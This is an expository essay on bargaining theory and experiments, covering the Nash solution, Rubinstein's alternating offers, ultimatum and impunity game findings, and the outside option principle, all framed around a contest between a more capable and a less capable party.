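# Bargaining power and the option to refuse when one party is far more capable than the other

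## What refusing an offer can protect

Bargaining is negotiation between parties who each gain by agreeing but who want different agreements. In the simplest case, A and B can divide 10 units of money if they agree on how to split it, and otherwise they get nothing. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a review of the mathematical theory, treats this problem as the archetype of the subject, with a dollar in place of the 10 units.

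Suppose A is far more capable than B, and they can divide 10 units between them but get nothing unless both agree. Each would rather have 1 unit than nothing, so the reasoning that would let A keep 9 would also let B hold out for 9. How much B's right to refuse is worth depends on what exactly A is better at and on whether B would really use it.

### The terms

The surplus is how much more the parties have in total with an agreement than without one. Here it is 10. The disagreement point is what each party gets until they agree, or if they never do. Here it is (0,0). If B had an income of 2 that stopped when the two agreed, the disagreement point would be (0,2) and the surplus would fall to 8.

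An outside option is what a party can get by leaving the negotiation for good and taking its best alternative. If a third person would pay B 3 units to walk away from A, B has an outside option of 3. This resembles the income of 2, but B can collect the 3 only by ending the negotiation with A. The distinction matters because, in the main model that Binmore and colleagues study, an outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than the party would get by continuing to bargain.

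Refusal means declining a deal, which leaves the other party no worse off than if the two had never met. If B turns down a 9:1 split, A gets 0, the same as if B had never existed. A threat is a declared intention to make the other party worse off than if the two had never met, at some cost to oneself, unless it complies. A threatens B if it says it will spend 1 unit to destroy 3 units' worth of B's property unless B signs. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) defines a threat differently, as any declared act that the speaker would have no incentive to perform, and one of its examples is a costly strike over a few cents of pay. Under the definitions above, a strike is roughly a refusal, because the employer loses only what the workers brought.

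A commitment binds a party to an action or rule that it might later prefer to drop. In Schelling's example, a man wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he will not pay it, and the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling notes that the seller could defeat the commitment by finding the third person and offering a modest sum to cancel the bet, warning that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third person will get nothing.

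A threat or refusal is credible if the party would carry it out when the time came. If B cares only about money, has no future dealings to consider and has made no binding commitment, its announcement that it will turn down 1 unit is not credible, because it would get 1 unit by accepting and nothing by refusing. A's threat to wreck B's property is not credible either, because once B has refused, the wrecking would cost A 1 unit and gain it nothing. Binmore and colleagues write that an opponent can dismiss such talk as "mere bombast".

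### The Nash bargaining solution

The standard prediction of how two parties will divide a surplus comes from *The Bargaining Problem*, in which Nash (1950) asked how much the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each. He considered only situations where neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so neither can make a threat and refusal is fully effective. He also assumed that both are highly rational, know each other's preferences, and have equal bargaining skill.

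Write x and y for what A and B receive, and a and b for what they get at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the available division, with neither party below its disagreement payoff, that maximises

(x − a)(y − b).

With the disagreement point at (0,0) and 10 units to share, y is 10 − x and the product of the two parties' gains is x(10 − x). Its slope, 10 − 2x, is zero at x = 5, so the split is 5:5, which gives a product of 25, compared with 9 for a 9:1 split. With the disagreement point at (0,2), the product becomes x(8 − x), which peaks at x = 4, so the split is 4:6. This is the same as giving B the 2 it would have had anyway and sharing the remaining 8 equally.

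Nash chose the product because he showed that it alone meets certain conditions a solution should satisfy, not because it looked fair. The parties should not settle on a division if another would make both better off. If the situation looks the same from either side, they should gain equally. If they would choose some division out of a large set, they should still choose it when some of the other divisions are removed. Their choice should not depend on the units in which each party's satisfaction is measured. For money, the first two conditions are enough, since they leave only the even split of the surplus. The other two are needed when the possibilities are lopsided. In that case, Nash rescales each party's utility so that the division with the largest product sits at (1,1). No available point then has a sum above 2, so he can enclose the whole set in a larger, symmetrical one for which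 (1,1) is clearly the answer, and then remove the added points without changing the answer.

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who own nine objects between them and have no cash. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the values Nash assigns to the objects, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale. If they could pay each other in money, they would make equal money profits.

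Nash's condition of equal treatment assumes that the two parties are equally skilled, so the even split does not show that ability makes no difference. Dropping that assumption requires a model of the haggling itself. In the model that Binmore and colleagues set out, A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or waits and makes a counter-proposal. They can go on alternating without limit, but delay makes the prize worth less to both. A does best to offer B exactly what refusing and proposing next would be worth to B. If each round of waiting leaves 90 per cent of the value, A keeps 10/1.9, about 5.26, and B gets about 4.74. As the rounds get shorter, A's advantage from proposing first disappears and the split approaches 5:5.

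That holds only if the two are equally patient. If the prize loses value for A at 1 per cent a day and for B at 9 per cent, the split approaches 9:1 in A's favour as the rounds become very short. This is a weighted form of the Nash solution, which raises each party's gain to a power before multiplying them. If delay instead costs each party a fixed sum per round, and A speaks first and has the lower cost, A takes all 10, however slight the difference. B can still refuse, but doing so hurts B more than it hurts A, and both know that. Attitudes to risk have a similar effect. In a model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), the party who minds risk more gets the smaller share.

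### Five ways to be more capable

Schelling objected to the phrase "bargaining power" because it suggests that the advantage goes to the strong or the clever, when often it does not. He writes that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to be paid if his eyes are bloodshot. Someone who can't understand a threat can't be deterred by it. So it matters which ability A has more of, and there are at least five possibilities.

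The more capable party, A, may control the bargaining procedure. If only A can make an offer and B can only accept or refuse it, as in the ultimatum game, B cannot propose its own terms. Binmore and colleagues exclude such models from their review because these models give all the bargaining power to the party making the offers. That conclusion depends on B accepting any offer that is better than nothing.

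A may instead be better at negotiating, which includes guessing what B would settle for, hiding its own limit, and choosing which arguments to raise and when. B's right to refuse can then be secure and still do little for B, because B may not recognise a bad offer. If A persuades B that there are only 6 units to divide, B will accept 3 and think it fair.

If A can hurt B, the problem falls outside Nash's original setting, because A can push B below 0 without B's agreement. In the preface to *Arms and Influence*, reproduced in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), Schelling remarks that it is easier to destroy than to create, and gives the example of a house that takes several man-years to build and an hour to burn. Three years after his first paper on the problem, Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to threats, which work by worsening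 the disagreement point.

A party that can predict the other has a different kind of advantage. If A knows how B will answer every possible offer, A can make the smallest offer that B will accept. A B who would accept 1 gets only 1, and can't get more by bluffing. But if B really would refuse anything under 5, A's best offer is 5, and B doesn't have to prove that it would refuse less because A already knows.

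Finally, A may be able to get the prize without B's consent. This can make B's consent worthless, while the other four abilities change how much B can get for it. Suppose that A can and will seize all 10 units if the talks fail, but would lose 1 unit by doing so. The disagreement point is then (9,0), only 1 unit of surplus remains, and the Nash solution gives A 9.5 and B 0.5. If A would lose nothing by seizing the prize, there is no surplus, and B's refusal withholds nothing that A wants.

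Real opponents tend to have several of these abilities at once, but the cases below treat each one separately as far as possible.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Suppose A has already offered B 1 unit, which B can only accept or refuse. If B considers only this one act, it accepts, because 1 unit is better than nothing. But B can instead choose a policy, a rule that fixes its answer to every offer A might make. If A knows B's policy, B gets 1 unit with "accept anything above zero" and 5 units with "refuse anything below 5". The second policy is better, but it requires B to turn down an offer of 1 unit and get nothing, which looks like a loss when B has to do it.

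Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal consequences from now on. On this view, B should accept because its answer cannot change an offer A has already made, though B should have committed itself to refusing beforehand if it had the means, since that could have influenced the offer. Logical decision theory is a family of views, including updateless and functional decision theory, on which one chooses as if setting the output of one's decision rule wherever others predict it. If A based its offer on a prediction of what B's rule would answer, B should reason as though it were settling both that prediction and its own reply. It should then refuse, because A offers 1 if B's rule accepts 1 and offers more if B's rule refuses it. If A chose its offer without regard to how B would respond, B loses 1 unit by refusing and protects nothing, so it should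 accept under both theories.

### The argument is open to both sides

If B, the weaker party, threatens to refuse any offer below 9 of the 10 units and A believes it, A will offer 9, because keeping 1 is better than getting nothing. But the threat doesn't depend on B being weaker, so A can make it too. If both follow through, their demands add up to 18 units when only 10 are available, and both get nothing. The symmetry problem is that anyone who advises B to stand firm has to explain why A would not follow the same advice.

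Game theory alone does not settle how the parties will divide what they are bargaining over. Binmore and colleagues observe that if A has bound itself to hold out for some share, B can do no better than hold out for the rest, whatever A's share is. Splits of 9:1, 5:5 and 1:9 are therefore all stable, meaning that neither party would gain by changing only its own demand. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A house buyer there who says "$16,000, cross my heart" gets that price, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". Because the first to commit gets their price, both have a motive to hurry (a commitment race).

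Neither party has to come first. Schelling (1958), in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, considers two players who have identical rights to speak, refuse and agree, and who must finish by midnight. Because recording an offer takes a little time, there is a last moment at which each player can change its offer. That moment is the same for both, so each acts then without knowing the other's final position.

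Schelling denies that rationality alone would lead two parties who reason alike to each demand 5, the most that both can demand without exceeding the total. He argues that their having the same rights does not show that each must expect an equal division. Some models do reach the even split by making larger demands riskier. In Rasmusen's, each party chooses how tough to be, more toughness always raises the risk that the talks collapse, and 5:5 is the only equilibrium. In Nash's 1953 model, as Binmore and colleagues present it, both parties are slightly unsure how much there is to divide, and as that uncertainty shrinks, the demands on which they can agree approach the Nash solution. These results give both A and B a reason to stop at 5, as long as the two are alike. When Rasmusen gives one party more "bargaining strength", the equilibrium is no longer even.

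## A take-it-or-leave-it offer: the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one person, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and another, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. In the standard experiment, the two are strangers who play once and cannot talk. Here A is the proposer and B is the responder. A is no cleverer than B and can't hurt B, and its whole advantage is that it makes the only offer.

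### The argument for offering the least

Suppose A and B have 10 units to divide and can't split a unit. Backward induction is the method of starting with the last decision in a game and working back to the first. The last decision is B's. If A has offered 1, B chooses between 1 and nothing, and if A has offered 4, B chooses between 4 and nothing. A B who cares only about money therefore accepts every positive offer. (If A offers 0, B gets nothing either way, so the argument doesn't settle its answer.)

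A decides first, but it can work this out beforehand. B will accept either 5 or 1, and offering 5 leaves A with 5 while offering 1 leaves it with 9, so A offers 1. Henrich (2000) gives the same prediction for $20 split in whole dollars, with the proposer keeping $19 and offering $1.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player would gain by changing only its own. B's strategy has to include an answer to every offer A might make. Suppose A's strategy is to offer 5, and B's is to accept 5 or more and refuse anything less. These strategies are a Nash equilibrium. A would get nothing if it offered less, and would keep less than 5 if it offered more. B can't gain by changing its strategy either. Planning to accept 3, for example, would earn it nothing extra, because A is going to offer 5.

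The same reasoning works if B refuses anything below 9 and A offers 9, or with any other figure in place of 9. Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that every division of the money is a possible equilibrium outcome.

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, in 1965. A subgame is the rest of the game from some decision onwards. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. After an offer of 3, the subgame is B's choice between 3 and nothing. Under the strategy "refuse below 5", B takes nothing, but B would do better to accept. The strategy therefore fails the test, even though A never offers 3 when it expects B to follow the strategy. Only the equilibria in which A offers 1 or 0 pass.

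Subgame perfection rules out refusals that are not credible. Logical decision theorists object that it judges B's strategy by offers which the strategy itself prevents. But there is also a simpler argument for accepting. For any given offer, the strategy "accept anything above 0" earns B at least as much as "refuse below 5", and it earns B more if A offers between 1 and 4.

### What people do

Werner Güth and two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, ran the first experiment on the game with a grant of 1,000 German marks. Most bargaining experiments at the time let people negotiate face to face, so a person's looks or manner could affect the result. Güth wanted to remove as much of this influence as he could. In the results, which they published in 1982, some responders turned down money, and the most common offer was half.

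Güth and Kocher describe the even split as an extremely robust finding. In standard experiments, proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent of the sum on average, and responders almost always accept such offers. Acceptance falls as the offer shrinks and quickly approaches zero below 20 per cent. Because responders often refuse low offers, proposers earn most by offering 40 or 50 per cent. The pattern extends beyond students in rich countries. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares Kenyan farmers with American students, and around 90 per cent of both groups accept an offer of 40 per cent.

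Inexperience doesn't explain this. In one experiment that Güth and Kocher review, people played 100 rounds with changing partners and moved quickly towards offering and demanding equal shares. Some participants do reason by backward induction, but they do worse than the others. More often than not they end up with no deal, because they don't foresee that the other person will find the resulting split unacceptable.

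Fear of refusal explains only part of A's generosity. In the dictator game, the responder must accept whatever the proposer gives. Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, cites an experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues in which about half of the proposers offered an even split in the ultimatum game and about 20 per cent did so in the dictator game. So some people share equally with a B who has no power, but more do so when B can refuse.

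Seeing the offer before answering also matters. In a variant called the Yes-No game, B accepts or refuses without knowing what A has proposed. B still has a veto, but can't use it to reject low offers while accepting high ones. In the first laboratory study of this variant, proposers offered less than in the ultimatum game but more than in the dictator game.

In these experiments, A has done nothing to earn the money or the right to divide it, which may be why half seems the natural share. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did. Hardly anyone then split the money evenly, and responders got about a third. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues gave the proposer's role to whoever scored better on a quiz, and this also made equal sharing less common. A party that can point to its greater ability may therefore be able to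 keep a larger share, even though B's power to refuse is unchanged.

### When the sum is a year's income

Turning down $1 out of $10 costs a responder little, so one would expect people to refuse low offers less often when more money is at stake. For a long time, studies with larger sums found little change in behaviour, but their proposers made few low offers, so there were few chances to see whether responders would refuse them.

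In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) set out to use much larger sums than anyone had before and to get more low offers, which they encouraged through the wording of the instructions. They ran the game in villages in Northeast India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, equal to 1.6 to 1,600 hours of work. As the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller percentage of it, though more in rupees, and responders became less likely to refuse a given percentage.

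The refusal rate fell most steeply at the highest stakes. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)*, an outline of the paper that appeared in 2015, reports that responders refused more than a quarter of the offers when the sum was about a month's income and 1 offer in 24 when it was about a year's income.

Twenty-four decisions are not many, but the direction of the result makes sense. Refusing a tenth of the smallest sum means giving up 2 rupees, while refusing a tenth of the largest means giving up 2,000, or the pay for 160 hours of work. If B will give up only a certain amount to refuse a bad deal, even a small share of a large enough sum will exceed that amount, and B will behave much as backward induction predicts. B's right to refuse then protects it least when it has the most to gain from agreeing. Andersen and colleagues varied the sum but not the responders' wealth, so their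 experiment doesn't directly show that poorer people give in sooner, though it would be surprising if they didn't.

### Why people refuse

Perhaps people dislike unequal outcomes. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt turned this idea into a model in 1999, which Rotemberg examines. When A has more than B, B values an offer of y out of 10 units at

y − α(10 − 2y),

which is B's money minus the gap between the two, weighted by a number α for how much B minds being behind. Refusing leaves both with nothing and no gap, which B values at 0. B therefore accepts when y is greater than 10α/(1 + 2α). If α is 1, the threshold is about 3.3, so B refuses 3 and accepts 4.

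The model explains refusals but does not easily explain even splits. However large α is, the threshold stays below 5, so if the money is finely divisible, a selfish A who knows B's threshold can always offer a little less than half and have it accepted. To explain even splits, Fehr and Schmidt must assume that many proposers would rather give a unit than keep it when the other person has less. Rotemberg objects that these people would also split evenly in the dictator game, so even splits should be equally common in both games, but they are not.

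Experiments also show directly that responders consider more than the final division. John Kagel and Katherine Wolfe added a third person who received money if the responder refused, so that a refusal could make the outcome more unequal. The size of that payment made no significant difference to how often responders refused. Sally Blount found that responders treat an offer drawn at random by a computer differently from one chosen by the proposer. People also accept low offers far more often when the proposer could not have offered more. An offer of 2 out of 10 leaves B equally far behind A whether or not the rules cap the offer at 2, but B is much more likely to accept it when they do.

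Rotemberg's own explanation is that most people are mildly altruistic and expect at least a little altruism from others. They become angry at anyone who falls short of this minimum and take pleasure in harming that person. If A could not have offered more than 2, its offer does not show that it is selfish, so B has no reason to be angry.

A can therefore get around B's refusal by making a low offer look innocent. In an experiment by Julian Conrads and Bernd Irlenbusch that Güth and Kocher review, proposers could choose not to know what the responder would receive. Responders then accepted almost every offer, and the proposers profited from not knowing.

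Others see refusal as punishment that serves the common good. Strong reciprocity is the theory that people reward cooperation and punish unfairness at their own expense, even when they will gain nothing from it later. On this view, B gives up money to teach A not to make low offers, which benefits A's future partners. If the same concern for fairness motivates both punishment and reward, people who refuse low offers should also be more generous and cooperative.

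Yamagishi and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, compared people's refusals of unfair offers with their behaviour in the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma (where each player does better by not cooperating, though both would do better if both cooperated), and the trust game (where one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return). They found no correlation. From participants' answers to questions afterwards, they concluded that people refuse to stop someone else from imposing an inferior status on them.

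Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found a similar result in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, which studied people who had been extraordinarily altruistic in real life. These altruists refused unfair offers no more often than a control group did. People who rated themselves as more altruistic did refuse more often, but the two groups did not differ on those self-ratings, so the ratings are a poor guide to who acts altruistically outside the laboratory.

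A more selfish motive would be reputation. If other people hear that B accepted 1 unit, they may offer B 1 unit too. This is a good reason to refuse in a village or a market, but people who play an anonymous game once have no reputation to protect. At most, they might be refusing out of habits that serve them well elsewhere.

The remaining explanation is evolutionary. People who refuse money end up with less than those who take it, so one would expect natural selection, or learning, to have removed the tendency to refuse. One answer is that this happens only slowly. If B refuses an offer of 1 unit out of 10, B loses 1. If B would have accepted 2, A loses the 8 units A could have kept. Because B loses so much less than A, the tendency to refuse might last long enough for proposers to adapt by offering more.

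Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, show that mistakes can't fully explain refusals. If every refusal were a mistake, refusing a larger offer would be a worse one, and fewer people should make it. The most common minimum acceptable offer should then be 0, and higher minimums should be steadily rarer. But when they pooled eight studies that had asked responders for their decisions in advance, they found that more people had a minimum between 25 and 50 per cent of the sum than below 25 per cent.

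Akdeniz and van Veelen also tested whether responders are selfish people who sometimes choose wrongly. Such people would still accept any positive offer more often than not, and would accept an offer of 0 half the time. In data from 11 other studies, responders refused a range of low offers more often than they accepted them. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that no theory will explain these refusals unless refusing brings some actual benefit.

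Commitment could supply that benefit. In a model that Martin Nowak and colleagues published in 2000, proposers can sometimes find out how little a responder will accept. They offer 1 to a responder known to accept it, and more to one known to refuse it. Each refusal still costs the responder money, but the better offers can make up for the loss. On this theory, people can benefit without calculating any of this, if they get angry or care about fairness reliably enough for others to expect it.

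The survey data count against theories in which refusing is purely a loss, but commitment is not the only theory that fits them. Strong reciprocity also gives refusal a benefit, if groups with many punishers outcompete other groups. Commitment explains how B itself can gain, but only if A has some idea of what B will do.

### When refusing costs the proposer nothing

In the impunity game, A keeps its share whatever B decides. If A offers 2 out of 10 and B refuses, A still gets 8 and B gets nothing. Refusing doesn't punish A and makes the outcome more unequal, so a desire for punishment or equality can't explain why someone refuses.

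Toshio Yamagishi's group found in three earlier studies that 30 to 40 per cent of responders still refused unfair offers, about half the rate in the ultimatum game. Just as many refused when the proposer would never learn of it, so their refusals were not messages to the proposer either. The group took this as evidence that many people who refuse are responding to an insult. The result also fits the idea of an evolved commitment, because others can count on a disposition only if it operates even when it achieves nothing.

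Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, doubt these results. They point out that responders in Yamagishi's studies had to decide in advance or faced offers arranged by the researchers, and may have suspected that no real person's money was involved. In their experiment, proposers and responders played 48 anonymous rounds with changing partners. Each proposer chose between a 50:50 and an 80:20 split without knowing whether the round was an ultimatum game or an impunity game, so unfair offers were equally common in both. Responders, who knew which game they were playing, refused 33.3 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 per cent in the impunity game.

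The proposers did not see how responders answered each offer, and they learned only their own total after all 48 rounds were over. Responders therefore could not build a reputation or teach a proposer anything during the session, but they still refused a third of the unfair offers when refusing would cost the proposer money.

Anger did not account for the difference. Responders reported more anger at unfair offers in the impunity game, where they hardly ever refused, than in the ultimatum game. Activity in the muscles used in frowning did not predict refusal either. A brain signal associated with violated expectations did predict it among responders with prosocial preferences. This seems to conflict with Yamagishi's finding that refusing is unrelated to prosocial behaviour, although one study measured preferences over payoffs and the other measured behaviour in different games.

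Buskens and colleagues had better controls, but their responders moved back and forth between the two games, which may have made it unusually obvious that refusing in the impunity game was pointless. Both groups found that people refuse much less when the proposer will keep the money anyway. The refusal rate fell by about half in Yamagishi's studies and by four fifths in Buskens's. Most, but not all, refusals in the ultimatum game therefore seem to depend on B's power to take the money away from A.

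### What the last offer is worth

The power to make the only offer is worth as much as the other side's expected readiness to accept. If A offers y and expects B to accept with probability q, A can expect to earn

(10 − y) × q.

If B is certain to accept 1, A can take 9. An even split that B is certain to accept earns A 5. An offer of 2 leaves A with 8 if B accepts, so it earns more on average than the even split only if B accepts more than five times in eight. In the experiments that Güth and Kocher survey, responders usually accept such offers much less often than this, so the even split usually earns A more. The responders in the experiment by Buskens and colleagues accepted an 80:20 split two times in three, which would give A an average of 5.3 in the ultimatum game, slightly more than the even split. If responders accepted an offer of 2 as readily as the Indian villagers accepted offers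 out of a year's income, A would average about 7.7.

An anonymous proposer knows nothing about the particular B, so it has to base q on people in general. A responder who would never accept 2 gets the same offer as one who always would, and ends up with nothing. Its refusal may still help later responders by making proposers more cautious. In one study of the Yes-No game, a few people refused without having seen the offer, and Güth and Kocher suggest that they were trying to help keep proposers from becoming greedier. But B can benefit from its own firmness only if A recognises it.

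The formula doesn't limit B to half, so the symmetry problem remains, and B could hold out for 9. In practice few responders try this. Most settle for half or less, and a few even refuse offers of more than half. People seem to share an idea of a fair division that limits B's demands as well as A's. The auctions and quizzes show that this idea can change when the proposer has a good claim to more.

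B's refusal also matters less if A has someone else to deal with. In a version of the game with several responders, each states the least it would accept, and A deals with the one who named the lowest figure, provided the offer meets it. If one responder holds out for 5 and another will accept 2, A loses nothing when the first refuses. Proposers in this version keep considerably more than half.

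## A better alternative elsewhere: the outside option experiment

In the ultimatum game, B can only accept or refuse. In most real negotiations, B can also make a counter-offer, and either party can leave and deal with someone else. In the standard theory, the right to make counter-offers can raise B's share from almost nothing to almost half, but the right to leave often adds nothing.

### Making counter-offers

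In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed the game of alternating offers introduced earlier, in which the parties lose value only through delay. A unit received one round later is worth d units now, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1.

Suppose both parties have the same d, and let x be the share that a player gets when it is that player's turn to propose. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x, which is worth dx now. It will therefore accept dx but nothing less. The proposer offers exactly that and keeps the rest:

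x = 1 − dx, so x = 1/(1 + d).

If d is 0, a refusal destroys the whole prize, so the proposer takes everything, much as backward induction predicts for the ultimatum game. If d is 0.5, the proposer gets two thirds. If d is 0.99, the proposer gets 5.03 of 10 units and the responder gets 4.97.

This calculation assumes that each player makes the same proposal whenever its turn comes. Rubinstein proved that the game has no other subgame-perfect equilibrium, and *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options* (Cunyat, 1998) gives a shorter proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let M be the largest share that a proposer gets in any such equilibrium, and m the smallest. A responder can always wait and get at least m as the next proposer, so M can't be more than 1 − dm. A responder never gets more than M by waiting, so m can't be less than 1 − dM. Together, these limits mean that M − m is at most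 d(M − m). Since d is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

The result gives one answer to the symmetry problem. If B says it will refuse anything below 9, A can ignore it, because refusing only gets B the chance to propose next, which is worth less than 5. B can ignore the same announcement from A for the same reason. As long as neither can bind itself to refuse, both can follow the argument to the end without making incompatible demands.

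Binmore and colleagues point out a gap in this answer. If the players must divide a dollar into whole cents, and waiting a round reduces its value by less than 1 per cent, every division is again a possible equilibrium outcome, because neither player has a reason to concede a cent to avoid a delay that costs less than a cent. They think this case is usually unrealistic, because people tend to count money more finely than they count the cost of a short delay.

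### Patience as power

When the parties have different discount factors, the same reasoning gives A, if A proposes first, a share of

(1 − d_B)/(1 − d_A d_B).

Suppose A keeps 90 per cent of the value when it waits a round and B keeps only 50 per cent. A gets 9.1 units out of 10 if it makes the first offer. B gets only 1.8 even if it goes first, because A could refuse, propose next and get 9.1. That is worth 8.2 to A now, so B has to offer it 8.2.

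In Rubinstein's model, being patient means losing little by waiting, as a company with large reserves might when it negotiates with a supplier who has to pay wages on Friday. A player never does worse by being more patient, if the other player's preferences stay the same.

### The right to leave

Muthoo (2009), in *Outside Options*, introduces the problem through a wage negotiation between a university, A, and an economist, B. Another university has offered B a job at a fixed wage. B won't work for A for less, but it isn't obvious whether A will have to match the offer, beat it, or respond to it at all.

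Suppose that A and B have 10 units to divide, that d is 0.99 for both, and that A makes the first offer. After refusing an offer, B can either make a counter-offer or leave for good and take its outside option. A gets nothing if B leaves.

If B's outside option is worth 3, B can refuse A's offer and either leave with 3 or make a counter-offer, which is worth 4.97 to B. B would never leave, so its threat to leave is not credible. A offers B 4.97, just as it would if the other job did not exist. As the players become more patient, the split approaches 5:5.

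If the option is worth 7, B would leave rather than accept 4.97. A therefore offers 7, because keeping 3 is better than getting nothing. A doesn't have to offer more, because B will accept 7 rather than make a counter-offer. In a counter-offer, B would have to leave A 2.97, which is what A could get by waiting to propose again. B would keep 7.03, but it would come a round later and so be worth only 6.96 now.

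According to the outside option principle, an outside option affects the outcome only if it is worth more than its holder would get by continuing to bargain. In that case, the holder gets the value of the option and no more. If both parties have options worth more than they would get by bargaining, and the options add up to more than the prize, they don't reach an agreement.

A simpler method would treat the 3 units as B's disagreement payoff and apply the Nash bargaining solution. B would then get 3 plus half of the remaining 7, or 6.5. Binmore and colleagues note that economists who modelled wage negotiations commonly did this. The mistake is to credit B with 3 units that it can collect only by giving up something better. The two methods compare as follows when the parties are very patient and A has no alternative:

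| B's outside option | B's share under the outside option principle | B's share if the option is the disagreement payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the simpler method, B gains half a unit for every extra unit in the option. Under the principle, B gains nothing from extra units until the option reaches 5, then gains a full unit for each one after that.

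The right answer is 6.5 if the parties are in no hurry but each refusal carries a small risk that some outside event will end the talks and leave B with its 3 units. Binmore and colleagues show that the disagreement point should then be set at the payoffs the parties would get from such a breakdown. Muthoo also separates this case from that of an outside option, because a party chooses whether to take up an outside option.

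An income that stops when the parties agree, such as strike pay, can also raise a party's share. Strike pay worth 3 to the workers would raise their share to 6.5, while other jobs worth 3 would leave it at 5. A weak party that can choose between the two should prefer the strike pay.

### The experiment

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two methods against each other in the laboratory. They considered it naive to treat outside options as disagreement payoffs, which was the usual practice.

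The table shows that the two methods' predictions differ most, by 2.5 units out of 10, when B's alternative is worth half the prize, so a test can best separate them there. Both methods predict an even split when B has no alternative, and both predict that B gets nearly everything when the alternative is nearly as good as the whole prize. In the experiment, the outside option principle's predictions performed well compared with the conventional ones.

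This is good evidence that people don't add half of every alternative to the holder's share, but weaker evidence that they reason as Rubinstein's players do. People who simply think that half is fair, and that nobody should have to accept less than they could get elsewhere, would agree on 5:5 when B's option is 3 and give B 7 when it is 7. The outside option principle predicts the same splits. The ultimatum game experiments give plenty of reason to think that many people start from half.

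Later work suggests that this attachment to an even split is strong. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) gave people disagreement payoffs, which should affect the division even when they are small. Participants earned these payoffs, so they had some claim to them. They made simultaneous demands in some games and bargained freely in others. About a quarter of the time, one party's disagreement payoff was more than half the total, so that party would lose by agreeing to an even split. People still responded less to their bargaining position than the theory predicts.

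Ignoring a modest alternative was strategically correct in the outside option experiment, but people also tended to do it in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment, where it was a mistake. A habit of starting from an equal split would explain both results. Cunyat is more sceptical about the principle itself, and remarks in a survey that economists widely accepted it even though many experiments contradict it.

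### Who can leave, and when

In the model behind the principle, a player can leave only after refusing an offer, so A always has a chance to keep B by offering enough before B leaves. Binmore and colleagues think this fits traditional face-to-face bargaining. They contrast it with markets where people make binding deals quickly over the telephone and a player can make an offer, then hang up if the other player refuses it.

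The right to leave after one's own offer is rejected is much stronger, because it can turn any offer into an ultimatum. If B believes that A will leave unless B accepts, B will accept anything at least as good as its own alternative. But it is unclear whether B should believe A's threat to leave.

Clara Ponsatí and József Sákovics studied a game in which either player can leave after any refusal, and Cunyat explains why even an exit worth nothing can then matter. If A has no alternative, it might still be willing to leave when it expects B to make the next offer as an ultimatum and take everything. A would get nothing either way, so its threat to leave is believable. But if both expect such threats to fail, A has good reason to stay. With a discount factor of 0.9 and worthless outside options, A can end up with anything from 1 to 10 units when it proposes first, depending on what the two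 expect of each other.

Here the symmetry problem returns in full. Each player can say "take it or I leave", and each player's threat depends on what would happen if the other said it next. Alternating offers no longer produce a unique division, even though neither player has gained a worthwhile alternative.

Shaked examined a version in which only one player, A, can leave, and only after B has rejected A's offer. Suppose B makes the first offer and d is 0.9. If A's option is worth less than 4.26, it has no effect, as the principle says, and A gets the usual responder's share of 4.74. If it is worth more than 8.1, A gets 9. Between those values there are many equilibria, and A may get far more than the option is worth. An option of 5, for example, can bring A anything from 5.56 to 9.

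Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, tested this difference in an experiment comparing "bazaars", where only the responder can leave after a refusal, with "high-tech markets", where the proposer can leave too. In theory, the first proposer should get much more in the high-tech market because the responder can no longer use delay against them. The results supported this prediction once Sloof accounted for a significant fraction of participants who disliked unequal outcomes. Concern for fairness again affected what the stronger party could get, but it didn't remove the advantage of being able to make a final offer.

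The timing of an alternative also matters. Suppose that B can leave only after refusing A's offers, that d is 0.9, and that B's option will be worth 7 when A makes its second offer but nothing before or after. In that round, A must offer B 7 and keep 3. One round earlier, when B proposes, B needs to offer A only 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, and keeps 7.3. At the start, A must offer B 0.9 × 7.3, or 6.57. In the model by Rubio that Cunyat describes, a single future round with a good enough option can change the deal today.

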